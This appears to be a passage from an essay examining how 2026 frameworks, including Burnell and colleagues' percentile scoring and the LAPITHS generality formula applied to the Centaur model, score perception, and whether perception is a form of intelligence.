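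Evaluators would give the same private tests of each faculty to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three imaginary systems and give no results for real ones. They think existing tests leave large gaps, especially in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In an announcement of the same name, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outside researchers to help build new tests through a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests.

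Scoring a machine by the percentage of people it outperforms brings back the difficulty that Yudkowsky's pigeons illustrate. Suppose 1,000 adults each name 100 out of 100 ordinary objects and a machine names 97. The machine outperforms nobody, so it ranks at the bottom on a task it does almost perfectly. If it named all 100, it would tie with everyone and still outperform nobody. On a hard task where most adults get about 30 out of 100, a machine that got 35 would rank above most people despite failing at nearly two-thirds of the task. Burnell and colleagues want tests that vary in difficulty for people, which should help, but any task that everyone can do will need a different kind of score.

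### Matching people's answers

LAPITHS, another framework from 2026, has a different purpose. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use it to judge how plausible an AI system is as a model of human thinking. One part of the judgement is generality, which they also base on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy. A system gets 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of four cognitive domains (quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing and language) and again for sensory and motor abilities. The formula is:

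generality = 0.5 × average of the four cognitive scores + 0.5 × sensory and motor score

They applied it to Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million decisions from psychology experiments. Centaur works only with text, so it scores 0 for vision, 0 for sensory and motor abilities, and 1 for each of the other three abilities. Its generality is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.375. Full marks for vision would raise this to 0.5.

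Generality counts for a quarter of the overall score, and Centaur gets 0.37 for it. Another quarter depends on how closely the system's performance matches people's, and Centaur gets 0.96 on one much-studied decision task. The remaining half depends on whether the system works the way theories of human thinking describe, and Centaur gets 0.17. Its overall score is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42. Perfect vision would add only about 0.03, because vision is one of four domains that together make up half of the generality score.

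Da Pelo and colleagues chose these weights because they think researchers too often assume that a machine that gives the same answers as people reaches them in the same way. To show that this doesn't follow, they gave ordinary language models some information about how the decision task worked. The best of these models predicted people's choices almost as well as Centaur did, without special training on the experiments.

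The warning applies to vision too. If a machine earned all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' points for visual processing, that would not show that it uses depth to judge lightness as people do. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that they measure what a system accomplishes, not how. We therefore can't learn from their scores whether a machine's perception involves inference, which was the best reason for calling human perception intelligent.

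### From part of the score to intelligence

All three frameworks include perception, but whether that makes perceiving a form of intelligence depends on why they include it. The 100 metres is part of a decathlon, and running it is an athletic achievement in its own right. Reading a number plate from 20 metres away is part of the British driving test, but it isn't a kind of driving. The test includes it because people who can't see the road can't drive safely.

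Perception could be in these scores for either reason. Burnell and colleagues give one that sounds like the driving examiner's. They write that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is true, but a system without arms would also be unable to do some of these tasks, so this reason doesn't show that perception is part of intelligence.

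A woman blind from birth would lose all ten points for visual processing on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and more for the parts of working memory and speed that use images. However well educated she was, she could not reach 90 per cent. With a geometric mean of the ten scores, her total would be close to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that they designed the scale for machines. But if the scale understates her intelligence, it measures how closely a system's abilities match those of a typical educated adult, and a system could match them less closely without being less intelligent.

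Even a perfect image classifier would earn less than 4 per cent, because recognising images is one of five tasks that share the 4 points for interpreting images and videos. It would be odd to describe the classifier as a small part of a general intelligence, because a set of equally narrow programs, each good at something different, could earn all the points without combining their abilities. GPT-4, by contrast, could discuss a great many subjects, though it scored 27 per cent and got no points for vision or hearing.

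Visual processing scores partly reflect general knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that recognising an image requires general knowledge as well as vision, since a system has to know what a golden retriever is before it can identify one.

An ability can correlate with *g* without being a form of intelligence, as Melnick and colleagues' results show. Among people who saw small moving patches equally quickly, those who needed longer to see which way large ones were moving tended to have higher IQs. This slowness may be a sign of an efficient brain, but nobody would call it a form of intelligence.
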